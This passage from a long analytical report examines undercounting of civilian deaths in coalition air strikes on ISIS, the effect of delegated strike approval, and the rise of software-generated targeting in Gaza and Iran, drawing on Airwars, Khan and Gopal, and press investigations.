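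Staff rarely looked for evidence on the ground. Khan obtained 1,311 assessments from September 2014 to January 2018. Investigators had visited the site in only one of them and interviewed witnesses or survivors in only two. The inquiry into the al-Jadida strike, with three site visits, was highly unusual. Captain Bill Urban, Central Command's spokesman, told Khan that investigators might be unable to reach sites in hostile territory. That was a good reason while ISIS held a district, but a poor one for the December strikes, because the reviewer signed off the case in September 2017, about seven months after Iraqi forces had taken eastern Mosul.

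### Strikes missing from the log

Most rejected reports never reached a video review. Staff closed about a quarter of them for lack of detail, and more than half because they found no matching strike or too many possible ones. In one case, an officer read that a strike in west Mosul had hit a funeral and searched the log for strikes near the closest cemetery. But the mourners were at the dead man's house, where Iraqi families usually gather, and Khan found that 11 people had died there.

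Outsiders could not easily supply the details staff needed, because the coalition usually gave a strike's location only as "near" a city. Airwars recorded five separate claims of civilian harm in Mosul for 14 March 2017 alone. The military later gave Airwars the coordinates of 341 incidents it had accepted, most of them accurate to within 100 metres. The coordinates helped families connect a death with an admitted strike, but not with one the military had failed to identify.

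The coalition's strike logs were unreliable. *The Uncounted* (Khan and Gopal, 2017) quotes an air force captain who assessed civilian casualties as saying that the coalition had "100 percent accountability" for where its weapons had landed. Khan and Gopal then asked about a direct hit on a water plant in Qaiyara, a town south of Mosul. Analysts replied that the strike was unlikely to be the coalition's, because the nearest one in the log was 600 metres away. But the coalition had published a video of its aircraft hitting the plant. A spokesman explained a similar error about the town's main bridge by saying that the coalition had carried out several strikes within an hour and logged only one.

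The coalition also left some deaths out of its public count after accepting them as credible. In September 2015 coalition aircraft bombed the homes of Basim Razzo and his brother in Mosul, killing four members of the family. Staff had filmed the houses for 95 minutes over three days and decided that they were an ISIS headquarters, partly because they saw no women or children outside. The coalition internally assessed the deaths as credible within six weeks but did not include them in its total. A spokesman later called the omission "an administrative oversight". The coalition confirmed the strike only after 15 months of letters and calls. The Baghuz case was also missing from the official reports.

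### The queue of reports

Assessment teams fell behind as the fighting intensified. In February 2017 the coalition received 41 new reports, completed 17 assessments and had 43 cases open at the end of the month, according to CJTF-OIR's *Combined Joint Task Force* (2017). By August it had 350 open. In October another 240 reports arrived and the backlog reached 695, according to MPR News' *Coalition strikes killed more than 800 civilians in fight against ISIS* (2017). At February's pace, clearing the backlog would have taken more than three years.

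Staff then worked much faster. By the end of December only 406 cases were open, and a single monthly report listed 207 dismissals. In September 2018 the coalition completed 104 assessments and rejected every one, according to Air Force Times' *Defeat ISIS coalition finds no civilian casualty reports credible in September* (2018). Few of those cases can have received much individual attention, but the rejections don't prove that the reviews were careless, because staff may have left the weakest reports until last.

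### The ground survey of 2017

To measure how often coalition strikes killed civilians, Khan and Gopal visited nearly 150 strike sites in northern Iraq between April 2016 and June 2017, rather than rely on others to report the deaths. Their main sample covered three areas: the small town of Shura, the centre of Qaiyara and Aden, a densely populated neighbourhood of eastern Mosul. Across these areas, they visited the site of every air strike they could identify from the period of ISIS rule, 103 in all.

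They worked street by street and used satellite images to find damage they might have missed. They excluded buildings wrecked by ground fighting or by neighbours taking revenge on ISIS families. At the remaining sites they interviewed survivors, looked for bomb fragments and traces of fighters, and checked each reported death with local officials, security forces or health workers. They also had more than 100 sets of coordinates that informants had reported as suspected ISIS sites.

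The Iraqi air force had also bombed the same places, so American analysts in Qatar were given the locations to check against their log. They counted a strike as probably the coalition's if it was within 50 metres of one in the log.

| Strikes included | Number | Strikes that killed civilians | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 metres of a logged coalition strike | 30 | 6 | At least 21 |
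| Within 600 metres | 65 | 15 | At least 54 |

By either measure, about one in five strikes killed civilians, 31 times the rate the coalition had acknowledged. It had acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 air strikes in Iraq, or one in 157. According to Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), an interview with both journalists, the 103 strikes in the full sample killed 75 civilians, and the coalition had acknowledged none of those deaths.

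Thirty strikes is a small sample, so even if Khan and Gopal had picked them at random from the whole war, the true share of strikes that killed civilians could plausibly be as low as one in ten or as high as one in three. But chance alone cannot explain the gap between their rate and the official one. At the official rate, thirty strikes would have only about a one in six chance of including any that killed a civilian.

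The choice of areas is a more serious problem, because all three were built up, whereas many of the 14,000 strikes hit vehicles or fighting positions in open country. But even if only a quarter of the coalition's strikes were in built-up areas like these, and none of the others killed a civilian, one strike in twenty would have killed civilians, about eight times the official rate.

Other features of the sample probably made the figure too low. It left out west Mosul and every strike after December 2016. Gopal thought that the coalition had better informants in this region than in western Iraq, because a large local tribe had long worked with the Americans. The sample also left out the children of ISIS members, whose families had fled or were in camps. The figure of 31 should not be applied to the whole war, but it seems safe to conclude that official figures missed most of the deadly strikes.

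In about half of the strikes that killed civilians, Khan and Gopal found no ISIS target nearby. An Iraqi official who supplied intelligence to the coalition told them he had reported a mortar under some trees in Qaiyara. By the time the coalition bombed the spot, ISIS had moved the mortar, and the strike killed five members of a family living there.

### What the 1,311 assessments recorded

Khan's later study started from the military's files. Staff had found 216 of the 1,311 reports credible, about one in six. Her team visited 60 sites from the credible reports and about three dozen where staff had rejected the report or not yet assessed it. She found that the military had often missed deaths even in the cases it accepted. The official toll was close to hers when journalists or aid groups had already investigated on the ground, but her count was nearly double in the other cases.

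The largest discrepancy was in Tokhar, a Syrian hamlet that special operations forces bombed in July 2016. The military accepted that between 7 and 24 civilians might have died among the fighters. Khan documented more than 120 civilian deaths in four houses where villagers had been sheltering every night from the fighting.

The files were also a poor guide to why civilians died. In more than half of the accepted cases, one or two people had walked or driven into the target area after the weapon was on its way. An overhead camera records such deaths well, but they made up only a tenth of the casualties the military acknowledged. Staff recorded that civilians had been mistaken for fighters in 4 per cent of cases, but at the sites Khan visited, this was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents and nearly a third of the casualties. Her sites were not a random sample, but the reviews were most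 likely to miss this kind of error, because reviewers who believed the target file would count dead civilians as fighters.

### Why the two totals differ

Airwars works mainly from local news, social media, statements by armed groups and reports by aid organisations. It includes a death in its estimate if the coalition has confirmed it or if the evidence is "fair", even if nobody has visited the site. Euronews (2018) described the "fair" grade as requiring at least two credible, uncontested claims and an acknowledged coalition strike nearby.

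Local sources alleged between 19,233 and 29,841 deaths. Airwars excludes more than half of these from its estimate because the reports are weak, because sources disagree about who was responsible, or for other reasons. The estimate's range reflects only differences between the reports Airwars accepted, so the true number could be outside it.

The coalition counted 1,475 deaths in 368 incidents, an average of about four per incident. Airwars counts 1,561 incidents, with an average of between five and nine deaths in each. Airwars has more than four times as many incidents but only about 1.3 to 2.1 times as many deaths per incident, so most of the gap in total deaths comes from incidents the coalition never accepted.

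Airwars has probably missed deaths too. In central Qaiyara, 13 strikes had killed 43 civilians, but Khan was certain of only two matches between the strikes she had surveyed there and Airwars's records. Chris Woods, who then ran Airwars, told the journalists that local reporting from Iraq was weak and that his group might be undercounting there.

Coalition members did not always agree with the coalition's assessments. Britain says it killed one civilian in its whole campaign against ISIS, in Syria on 26 March 2018. The coalition's assessment found that the strike killed no civilians, and the strike is missing from the British records that Airwars obtained. In January 2026 a tribunal ruled that the defence ministry could withhold its documents on the case, but said that the lack of a published procedure could undermine public confidence, according to Airwars' *Secrecy around UK military civilian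 harm ‘risks undermining public confidence’* (2026).

### The military's objections

Townsend, who had just left command of the coalition, argued in September 2017 that outside counts of civilian deaths were vastly inflated. He said the critics could not make assessments as detailed as the coalition's and often relied on scant information from questionable sources.

Only the military had the target files and strike videos. Reports from ISIS territory could be propaganda or blame the wrong air force, and some of the people local sources counted as civilians may have been fighters. But Khan and Gopal's survey did not depend on anonymous posts, and it found more strikes that killed civilians than the coalition admitted. Even ISIS's news agency was right that civilians had died in al-Zirai.

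The coalition also said it would reopen a case if it received new evidence, and it sometimes did so. In October 2019, after a report from The New York Times, it accepted that a strike in Qaiyara four years earlier had killed one civilian, according to CJTF-OIR's *Combined Joint Task Force*. Reopening cases was to the coalition's credit, but it depended on someone outside the military being able to investigate. Harrigian, the American air commander in the region, told Khan and Gopal that finding the truth would take "a combination of both" the view from the air and interviews on the ground.

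### How uncounted deaths affect later strikes

By August 2017, Central Command was reporting credible evidence of civilian casualties in 0.33 per cent of "engagements". Each strike included about two engagements on average, so the rate per strike was about twice as high, at about one in 146.

Suppose a command carries out 1,000 strikes that it expects to kill no civilians, but 200 of them do. If reviewers recognise one in thirty of those 200, the command will record about seven failures and conclude that its estimates are right more than 99 per cent of the time. If it then loosens its approval rules and 400 of the next 1,000 strikes kill civilians, it will record about 13. In a month with 100 strikes, recorded cases would rise on average from less than one to slightly more than one, which nobody could distinguish from chance.

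The same problem weakens the defence of the Hawija strike. That defence relied on thirteen attacks on other bomb factories with no recorded collateral damage. If staff assessed those attacks the way they assessed the one on the car-bomb factory in Mosul, where nobody could find the video, some of the thirteen may also have killed civilians.

Delay also made the results less useful. The assessment of the December 2016 strikes was finished more than eight months later, after the coalition had carried out thousands more strikes.

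The military seldom studied even the civilian deaths it acknowledged. Only a quarter of the files on cases it judged credible contained any further review, recommendation or lesson, and the forms had no specific boxes for the causes of an error. Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser, tried to analyse the files together for a 2018 Joint Chiefs study. Khan reports that almost all of Lewis's findings were cut. The published study relied mainly on interviews with assessment officers.

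The records still omit some information needed to compare ways of choosing targets. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used artificial intelligence in particular strikes. Without that information, nobody can work out whether AI-assisted strikes killed civilians more or less often than others.

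### The reform plan and the cuts

In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives. That strike and Khan's articles led Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin to adopt the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response plan in 2022. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon assigned around 200 people to it, including about 30 at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Michael McNerney, the lead author of RAND's report on civilian casualty policy, became the centre's director.

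Under the plan, staff would map where civilians lived before a campaign and keep the map up to date. After a report of harm, they would find out what had gone wrong and use the lessons in training. Wes Bryant, a former air force targeting specialist who worked at the centre, said that Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of the Joint Special Operations Command, ordered thorough reviews of past strikes that had gone wrong and changed procedures as a result. The war against ISIS had lacked this kind of correction, though the programme never had to handle hundreds of reports a month.

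Critics said that the law of war and the targeting process already protected civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate when they needed to act quickly. The concern about hesitation is reasonable for extra checks before a strike, but it is a poor argument against counting the dead afterwards, because counting doesn't delay strikes.

The programme began to collapse in late February 2025, a month after Hegseth took office and made "lethality" his priority. Former staff told ProPublica that by March 2026 around 90 per cent of it was gone and most commands had at most one adviser. Central Command had cut its team from ten people to one, then refilled "a handful" of the posts for the war with Iran. The centre still exists because the Pentagon needs Congress's approval to close it, but Bryant said it had no mission or budget.

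The 90 per cent figure is an estimate by opponents of the cuts, many of whom had lost their jobs. The Pentagon did not respond to ProPublica's questions. In a Senate hearing in the summer of 2025, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said he was committed to making the programme's ideas "part of our culture". But one adviser and a few replacements could not investigate about eight reports a day, the rate at which the coalition received them in October 2017.

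## Whether faster or delegated approval raised civilian harm

By the spring of 2017, the coalition's commander and its critics agreed that air strikes were killing more civilians than before, but they disagreed about why. Chris Woods of Airwars blamed changes to the rules. Radio Canada International's *Civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria mount* (2017) reports him saying that the coalition hit fewer targets in Syria in March than in February, yet likely civilian deaths there rose sixfold. The commander, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, said the rule changes had little to do with it. The Cipher Brief reports that he blamed west Mosul's denser buildings, ISIS's two and a half years of preparation there, and the number of residents caught in the crossfire.

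### Four changes that tend to come together

Arguments about "looser rules" usually treat several changes as one. A command can carry out more strikes, spend less time on each, let lower-ranking officers approve them, or raise the casualty threshold. One change often leads to another. Approval is faster when a colonel doesn't have to call a general, and a command with more approvers can handle more requests.

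Delegating approval can reduce the average number of civilians killed per strike and still raise the total. Suppose, with invented figures, that a command carries out 100 strikes a month, which kill an average of 0.5 civilians each, or 50 in all. It then delegates approval to officers nearer the front, who make fewer mistakes. The average falls to 0.4, but the number of strikes doubles to 200, so monthly civilian deaths rise by 60 per cent, to 80.

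Different evidence would be needed to isolate each change:

| Change | Evidence that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| More strikes | Months with the same rules and similar fighting but different numbers of strikes. If only the number matters, deaths per 100 weapons should stay level |
| Less time per strike | Strikes on similar targets by the same approvers, sorted by the minutes between request and attack |
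| Lower approving rank | Similar requests that colonels and generals decided in the same weeks, with the same video and the same time |
| Higher casualty threshold | Strikes with estimates between the old limit and the new one, and the number of civilians they killed |

The strike cells' logs and target files would contain much of this, but only scattered examples are public. Outsiders mostly have monthly totals.

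### Mosul before and after 26 December 2016

Iraqi forces began their attack on Mosul in mid-October 2016. On 26 December, Townsend's directive let American combat advisers approve some strikes themselves. The table covers the three months before and the three months after the directive. It combines coalition figures for strikes and weapons with estimates of likely deaths from monthly reports such as Airwars' *International airstrikes and civilian casualty claims in Iraq and Syria* (2017). Figures marked "about" are calculated from percentage changes in those reports.

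| Month | Strikes near Mosul | Likely deaths in Mosul | Weapons, Iraq and Syria | Likely deaths, Iraq and Syria | Deaths per 100 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | about 129 | up to 83 | about 3,040 | 122–148 | 4.0–4.9 |
| November | 154 | 48–52 | 2,709 | 142–186 | 5.2–6.9 |
| December | about 98 | up to 100 | about 2,930 | 134–187 | 4.6–6.4 |
| January 2017 | 130 | 169–195 | 3,606 | 254–369 | 7.0–10.2 |
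| February | 137 | up to 64 | 3,440 | 110–118 | 3.2–3.4 |
| March | 152 | 156–355 | 3,878 | 477–1,216 | 12.3–31.4 |

The weapons column leaves out artillery and army rockets, but the deaths include people killed by them, so the figures in the last column are too high. Using a wider coalition count of about 8,500 weapons for March lowers that month's rate to between 5.6 and 14.3. The number of strikes is a poor guide to the amount of bombing, because one "strike" could hit dozens of targets. On 17 March, the day of the al-Jadida bombing, the coalition reported four strikes near Mosul against 118 targets.

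Most of the likely deaths in March were in Syria, so the rate for Mosul is calculated separately here. According to Airwars, the coalition used 2,842 weapons in Mosul in January, including some artillery. That gives 5.9 to 6.9 likely deaths per 100 weapons.

Airwars' *Missing in action* (2017) reports that the coalition had used more than 9,500 weapons in the battle by mid-January. Even if all of January's 2,842 were used before that date, at least about 6,650 were used in 2016. Likely deaths in Mosul from October to December numbered at most 235, which gives a rough upper limit for 2016 of 3.5 deaths per 100 weapons, provided the two weapon counts cover the same kinds of weapon.

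On these figures, harm per weapon in Mosul rose by at least two-thirds in the month after the directive. Khan and Gopal, surveying strike sites in the region at the time, also noticed a sudden increase. Gopal told Airwars that the number of cases they documented in east Mosul within 15 days was "like night and day".

The timing supports Woods, but it is also consistent with harm rising because Iraqi forces renewed their offensive at the end of December, after weeks of slow progress. On 29 December, three days after the directive, local sources reported up to 41 deaths from strikes supporting the offensive, according to Airwars. Monthly totals are too coarse to separate the effects of two events so close together.

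In February the directive was still in force, but likely deaths across Iraq fell to between 62 and 64. Airwars explains that Iraqi troops had paused to reorganise and needed less air support until they attacked the west side on 19 February. Reported deaths rose again within days. The fall is partly due to how incidents were graded, because the likely total excludes another eleven incidents in Iraq, with at least 218 reported deaths, for which sources disagreed about who was responsible. Even so, the pace of the ground battle clearly had a large effect on the death toll.

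The coalition used more than 5,500 weapons to support the Mosul operation in March, which gives a rate of 2.8 to 6.5, no higher than January's. But the lower figure evidently excludes al-Jadida, where Airwars at the time put the toll above 230. Airwars also set aside 44 contested incidents in Iraq with at least 1,017 reported deaths. If the coalition caused at least a quarter of those deaths, the March rate would exceed January's.

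Airwars' totals for the whole battle are 1,066 to 1,579 likely deaths from more than 29,000 weapons. Subtracting the figures up to mid-January leaves roughly four to six deaths per 100 weapons for the rest of the battle, somewhat above the 2016 limit but mostly below the January rate.

Harm per weapon was also rising before the directive. Across Iraq and Syria, likely deaths rose by 70 per cent between 2015 and 2016 while the coalition released only 7 per cent more weapons, so deaths per weapon rose by about 60 per cent. Airwars attributed the rise to fighting in cities. The first round of delegation and the higher casualty limits of that period may also have contributed.

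An air strike in east Mosul on 13 December 2016, before the directive, closely resembles the one in al-Jadida. It killed eleven members of the Mahmood family, who had packed to leave and were finishing their lunch. A relative said someone had apparently seen an ISIS sniper on a roof two houses away.

The coalition's own counts were too low to show a change. By early March 2017, it had counted 21 civilian deaths since November, according to Middle East Eye's *US coalition 'kills hundreds' of Mosul civilians in one week* (2017).

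### Other explanations for the rise

The move to the dense west side helps to explain March but not January, because the ground attack there had not yet begun.

Trapped civilians could explain the harm in both months. Three months into the battle, about 200,000 people had left, fewer than expected, according to CIVIC and InterAction. As ISIS lost ground, families crowded together, as they did at al-Jadida. A bomb on one house could then kill many more people, even if the approval process had not changed. But an approver who knew about the crowding could have asked for a smaller weapon or a longer look, so crowding does not rule out the approval process as a partial cause.

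ISIS forced civilians into areas of fighting, used them as shields and shot people who fled. It did this in both halves of the city, so its tactics explain a high toll better than they explain a sudden rise.

The Iraqi forces asking for strikes also changed. The elite units that aid workers considered most careful had suffered heavy losses, and less well-trained troops played a larger role in the west. An Airwars researcher who had spent time at the front said that by the end of December the aim had become to free the rest of the city "at any price". Hurried requests could increase civilian harm regardless of who approved the strikes.

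Larger weapons could also have raised civilian harm. Human Rights Watch's *Iraq* cites satellite images of one west Mosul neighbourhood that show more than 380 craters from seven weeks of fighting, consistent with large air-dropped bombs.

Better reporting probably accounts for some of January's rise, because journalists and relatives could reach east Mosul once Iraqi forces had taken it. Rescuers began to recover the Mahmood family's bodies only on 14 January. But in the west, reporting grew more confused as the fighting intensified. According to IBTimes UK, the Associated Press attributed at least 3,200 deaths in the battle to Iraqi or coalition fire. That is two to three times Airwars' range for the coalition alone.

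Hal Brands, a former Pentagon adviser, blamed "relaxed rules of engagement, hard urban fighting and an unimaginably brutal enemy" in The Washington Times (2017). He was probably right that there were several causes, but the monthly figures cannot show how much each contributed.

### When the bombing slowed

In March 2017 the coalition hit 366 targets around Raqqa, 38 per cent fewer than in February, but likely civilian deaths rose from around 50 to at least 275. Weak reporting in February explains only part of this rise. Deaths per target still roughly quadrupled if February's total includes all 64 or more deaths from its poorly sourced incidents and March's total includes none from its own.

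As Woods argued, something other than the number of strikes had changed, but the December directive is a doubtful explanation. In January the coalition more than doubled its strikes around Raqqa, yet likely civilian deaths fell from 54–82 to 40–59. If the directive was responsible, its effect took two months to appear.

The movement of displaced families is another possible cause. On 21 March the coalition bombed a former school in al-Mansoura, west of Raqqa, and by local accounts killed at least 33 civilians. Townsend denied that the strike had killed any. Local media had been reporting since late February that displaced people were moving to the area, so a reviewer of any rank who followed those reports might have questioned the target.

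In Mosul, the number of targets fell by 59 per cent in the last days of March, after al-Jadida, and reported civilian deaths fell by 75 per cent. Daily Sabah's *Civilian death count in battle for Iraq's Mosul at least 9000* (2017), an Associated Press investigation, says the fight stopped for three weeks and Iraqi special forces could no longer request strikes on buildings, only on nearby gardens and roads. Airwars still recorded deadly incidents on 26 and 30 March, so the pause was not complete. The ban on hitting buildings may explain why deaths fell faster than targets. But al-Jadida had made the earlier death toll exceptionally high, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway.

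Raqqa in the summer is the clearest case of deaths following the amount of bombing. Haddad, Habib and colleagues (2017), in the July report of the same Airwars series, found that the number of weapons the coalition used there fell by 32 per cent between June and July, from 4,400 to 3,012. The minimum number of likely deaths fell by 33 per cent, from 340 to 229, so deaths per 100 weapons hardly changed (7.7 and 7.6). This compares only two months, but it is what one would expect if the coalition kept using the same methods but bombed less.

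### Afghanistan after 2009

In Afghanistan, commanders tightened their rules on air strikes during the war. In May 2009, American air strikes during a long firefight in Farah province killed at least 26 civilians. Central Command found the strikes lawful but recommended tactics that put avoiding civilian casualties first "absent a direct or imminent threat", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine (2009). General Stanley McChrystal took command in June and soon issued a directive restricting air attacks. *Minimizing civilian harm in populated areas* (2017) describes how he and later commanders of ISAF, the NATO-led force, limited the use of some air-delivered weapons in populated areas.

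*Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), written by Larry Lewis for Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, draws together four years of military studies. It concluded that rules and directives issued in Afghanistan in 2005, 2007 and 2008 had failed to stop the worst incidents. After mid-2009, ISAF, the NATO-led force there, caused fewer civilian casualties, both in total and on average in each air strike that harmed civilians. Directives worked better when they addressed the causes of past incidents, and commanders backed the new ones with training.

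War on the Rocks' *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns* reports that civilian deaths caused by ISAF had fallen 69 per cent by 2012. *Recounting the Dead* cites preliminary evidence that casualties from air attacks fell after 2010. It also cites a 50 per cent fall in casualties from soldiers firing at approaching vehicles, after commanders issued separate directives on such shootings.

These figures do not isolate the effect of the directives. ISAF had reliable casualty counts only from 2009, the year the rules changed. The 69 per cent fall is in deaths, not deaths per strike. American strategy also began at the same time to put more weight on winning over the population. *From Principle to Practice* argues that the US military tried seriously to reduce harm from air strikes only when its doctrine required this, and that outside pressure had little immediate effect.

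Critics of restraint feared that it would lead to more deaths among soldiers. Lewis found "no apparent cost to mission effectiveness" and no increase in friendly casualties. According to War on the Rocks, the rate of troop deaths in ground engagements was 7 per cent lower in 2012 than in 2006, before the first directive. Equipment, tactics and the number of troops also changed in those six years, so restraint may have increased the death rate while other improvements lowered it. Still, the comparison is evidence against a large increase.

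The result from Afghanistan may not apply to Mosul, because a patrol that comes under fire from a village can sometimes withdraw, while the Iraqi army had to take the city street by street. CNA's *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large Scale Combat Operations* (2024) argues that reducing civilian harm also makes force more effective in high-intensity war, but the war in Afghanistan was not a test of that claim.

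The Afghan reforms mostly concerned time and the conditions for attacking, not the approver's rank. Lewis found that the main cause of civilian casualties was misidentification, often by troops who thought they saw hostile intent. One remedy was to take more time before attacking when that was safe.

### Approvers near the target and far away

An approver near the front can have fresher information. Residents told Airwars' researcher in Mosul that jets would bomb a building twenty minutes after ISIS fighters had fired from it, even if the fighters had gone. In such cases a quicker decision would be more likely to hit the fighters, and an adviser in touch with the troops outside might learn that the fighters had left. Similarly, ISIS moved a mortar in Qaiyara before the coalition bombed the spot.

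Delegation can also make it easier to wait. An adviser with standing authority can hold off and decide again in ten minutes, while officers who have spent half an hour getting a distant general's permission may be reluctant to pass up the strike. Brigadier General Rick Uribe told the Los Angeles Times that controllers called off or redirected attacks "all the time". Lewis also noted that operations with Afghan partners tended to cause fewer civilian casualties than those that international forces carried out alone. This may be because local soldiers are better at telling hostile behaviour from ordinary life.

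Distance also has advantages, because people far from the fighting are not afraid for their own lives and may have a better picture of it. On 3 December 2016 the crew of a British Reaper drone over Mosul warned other coalition forces about a large number of civilians who might be in danger, according to the British government's log, *RAF air strikes in Iraq and Syria*. At Baghuz, staff in Qatar could see women and children whom the officer calling in the strike had missed.

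But people watching from a distance can share a mistake for a long time. In PBS's *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes*, Lewis describes a 2010 strike in Afghanistan. Special forces knew roughly in which direction the enemy was, and a drone picked out the nearest vehicles in that direction. The drone followed all three vehicles, but this did not correct the assumption that the people in them were fighters. Aircraft then attacked the vehicles, killing dozens of civilians.

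In most of these cases, the person with the better view prevented harm or could have. That person was sometimes near the front and sometimes in another country.

### How strong the evidence is for each change

There is strong evidence that more strikes kill more civilians in total. Civilian deaths and the number of weapons used both fell in Raqqa in July 2017, and deaths in Mosul rose and fell with the ground offensives. But the number of strikes cannot explain why strikes around Raqqa were so much deadlier in March than in February.

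There is moderate evidence that less time per strike raises civilian harm. It comes from the Afghan experience, RAND's findings on Raqqa, and the contrast between planned and short-notice strikes in Iraq in 2003. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of time, because urgent targets also tend to be harder to identify and closer to civilians. Extra time helps only if someone uses it to find new evidence.

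The evidence that letting lower-ranking officers approve strikes raises civilian harm is weak. The rise in harm in Mosul in January 2017 is consistent with such an effect, but the renewed offensive explains it about as well. The strike that killed the Mahmood family came before the directive. The al-Jadida strike went through a strike cell. Delegation may have done most of its harm indirectly, by allowing more strikes. The figures do not rule out a direct effect, and a small one would probably not show up in them.

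A higher casualty threshold allows some strikes that commanders would previously have referred upwards or dropped, but almost no one has measured its effect on the death toll. The higher limits in parts of Iraq roughly coincided with the rise in deaths per weapon in 2016. But even a threshold of zero would not have stopped the strikes at Hawija and al-Jadida, because planners expected no civilian deaths there.

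## Machine-generated targets in Gaza and Iran

In Kosovo, NATO kept running short of approved targets. Clark wanted 2,000, his planners struggled to find enough that were worth bombing, and aircraft flew fewer missions than they could have. Decision-support systems, software that finds, ranks or assembles targets for people to approve, can end that shortage. Israel used such systems in Gaza from 2023, and the United States used one in Iran in 2026. In both wars, the new difficulty was checking targets as fast as the software could produce them.

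### When checking becomes the slow step

Suppose, with invented figures, that one candidate target in twenty is a mistake. A staff with 100 working hours a day reviews 100 targets for an hour each and catches four of the five mistakes, so one wrong strike goes ahead. Software then raises the number of candidates to 1,000 a day, which leaves the staff six minutes for each, and they catch only one mistake in five. They miss 40 of the 50 mistakes, so a tenfold increase in targets leads to forty times as many wrong strikes.

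More accurate software could make up for some of this. To keep wrong strikes at one in a hundred, it would have to cut mistakes among its candidate targets from one in twenty to one in eighty. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the British defence research institute RUSI, accepts that in theory analysts could use machine learning to combine many intelligence reports and decide much more accurately. But a command can know whether accuracy has improved only if it counts its mistakes, which the coalition fighting ISIS did badly.

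People also tend to defer to a machine's conclusion even when their job is to correct it. This tendency is called automation bias, and more time for review does not necessarily prevent it. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. By her account, the ship's combat system had marked the airliner with a fighter jet icon, and the crew believed it despite contradictory data.

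Software can also correctly detect a vehicle without establishing who is in it. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, in Syria. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation that draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that American software detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, known as Barakat. He said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim.

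### The order of October 2023

Hamas-led gunmen attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Immediately afterwards, the Israeli military gave mid-ranking officers the power to approve attacks on many kinds of military target, even if a strike might kill as many as 20 civilians. The New York Times reported this in December 2024, and ThePrint's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* carried a Reuters summary. According to The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7, fueling high death toll*, seven reporters interviewed more than 100 people for the investigation, including senior military officials. (The IDF, or Israel Defense Forces, is the Israeli military.)

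The Israeli order gave mid-ranking officers roughly the discretion that NATO had given its top commander in Kosovo, who could approve a strike on a fixed target if it might cause fewer than 20 civilian casualties. In the war against ISIS, one-star generals had a limit of about ten in parts of Ramadi.

The military also removed a limit on the total number of civilians that its strikes could put at risk each day, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper that carried the same agency's report. This may have mattered as much as the threshold. Under a daily limit, commanders have to decide which strikes are worth the risk. Without one, officers could approve fifty strikes in a day, each putting 20 civilians at risk, and endanger 1,000 people without exceeding their authority. A daily limit matters more when software supplies targets faster, because a threshold for single strikes doesn't restrict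 the number of strikes.

The effect of a threshold also depends on how staff estimate the number of civilians at risk. The Forward reports that the military used contested methods to assess that risk and struck with less intelligence than in previous conflicts. If a method counts only half the people in a building, a limit of 20 in practice allows up to 40.

Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* states that the newspaper used the group's data to show the effect of the change, including 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. Very deadly strikes were therefore frequent, but the count can't be used to separate the effect of the change from the effects of how intense the bombing was or how crowded Gaza was.

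### Twenty seconds for each name

The Israeli military used a system called the Gospel to produce potential targets. Another system, Lavender, marked people as suspected militants because of their apparent links to Hamas. At one stage it had marked 37,000 people, according to Airwars. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from unnamed Israeli intelligence sources who spoke to Yuval Abraham of the magazine +972.

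Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), an introduction to Abraham's article, reports that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the system's lists, without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had chosen a person. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure the person was male. He said he did dozens a day and had "zero added-value as a human".

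One person spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or three weeks of ten-hour days. If each review took an hour, ten people would need a year of ten-hour days with no days off. An army at war might well refuse to wait that long. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* notes that Middle East Eye had earlier quoted an Israeli intelligence official who said that having a person review every machine-generated target was "not feasible at all".

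But lack of time does not fully explain why the source spent only 20 seconds on each name. At that rate, even ninety names take only half an hour. He may have had other duties, but he could probably have spent longer on each name if his superiors had required it. RUSI suggests that such short reviews came from automation bias, pressure to approve many targets and tired analysts.

Fortune (2024) reports that the sources also said the military routinely used unguided bombs on these targets because their value was low. One of them said, "Once you go automatic, target generation goes crazy." In Kosovo, Clark's staff had padded their list with the "stop signs and fire hydrants" that Short complained of. The longer list in Gaza, by these accounts, included junior militants. A low-ranking fighter may be a lawful target, but killing him justifies much less harm to the people around him than killing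 a commander would.

Israel's military "outright" rejects the claim that its software was part of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). It told reporters that analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. It describes the systems as tools for managing intelligence and finding correlations in data.

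The military may well have required analysts to examine each target. Its statement describes that requirement, while the sources describe what some analysts did in the first weeks of the war, so both could be true. The 20-second figure is one officer's description of his own practice, and nobody has published records that would give an average. Some reviews were probably this short, but nobody outside the military can say how many.

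### What the Maven Smart System does

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring artificial intelligence into military operations. Analysts could not keep up with the drone video being collected, and some of it went unwatched. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. The project's best-known product is the Maven Smart System, a map-based program that American forces use to find targets and organise strikes on them.

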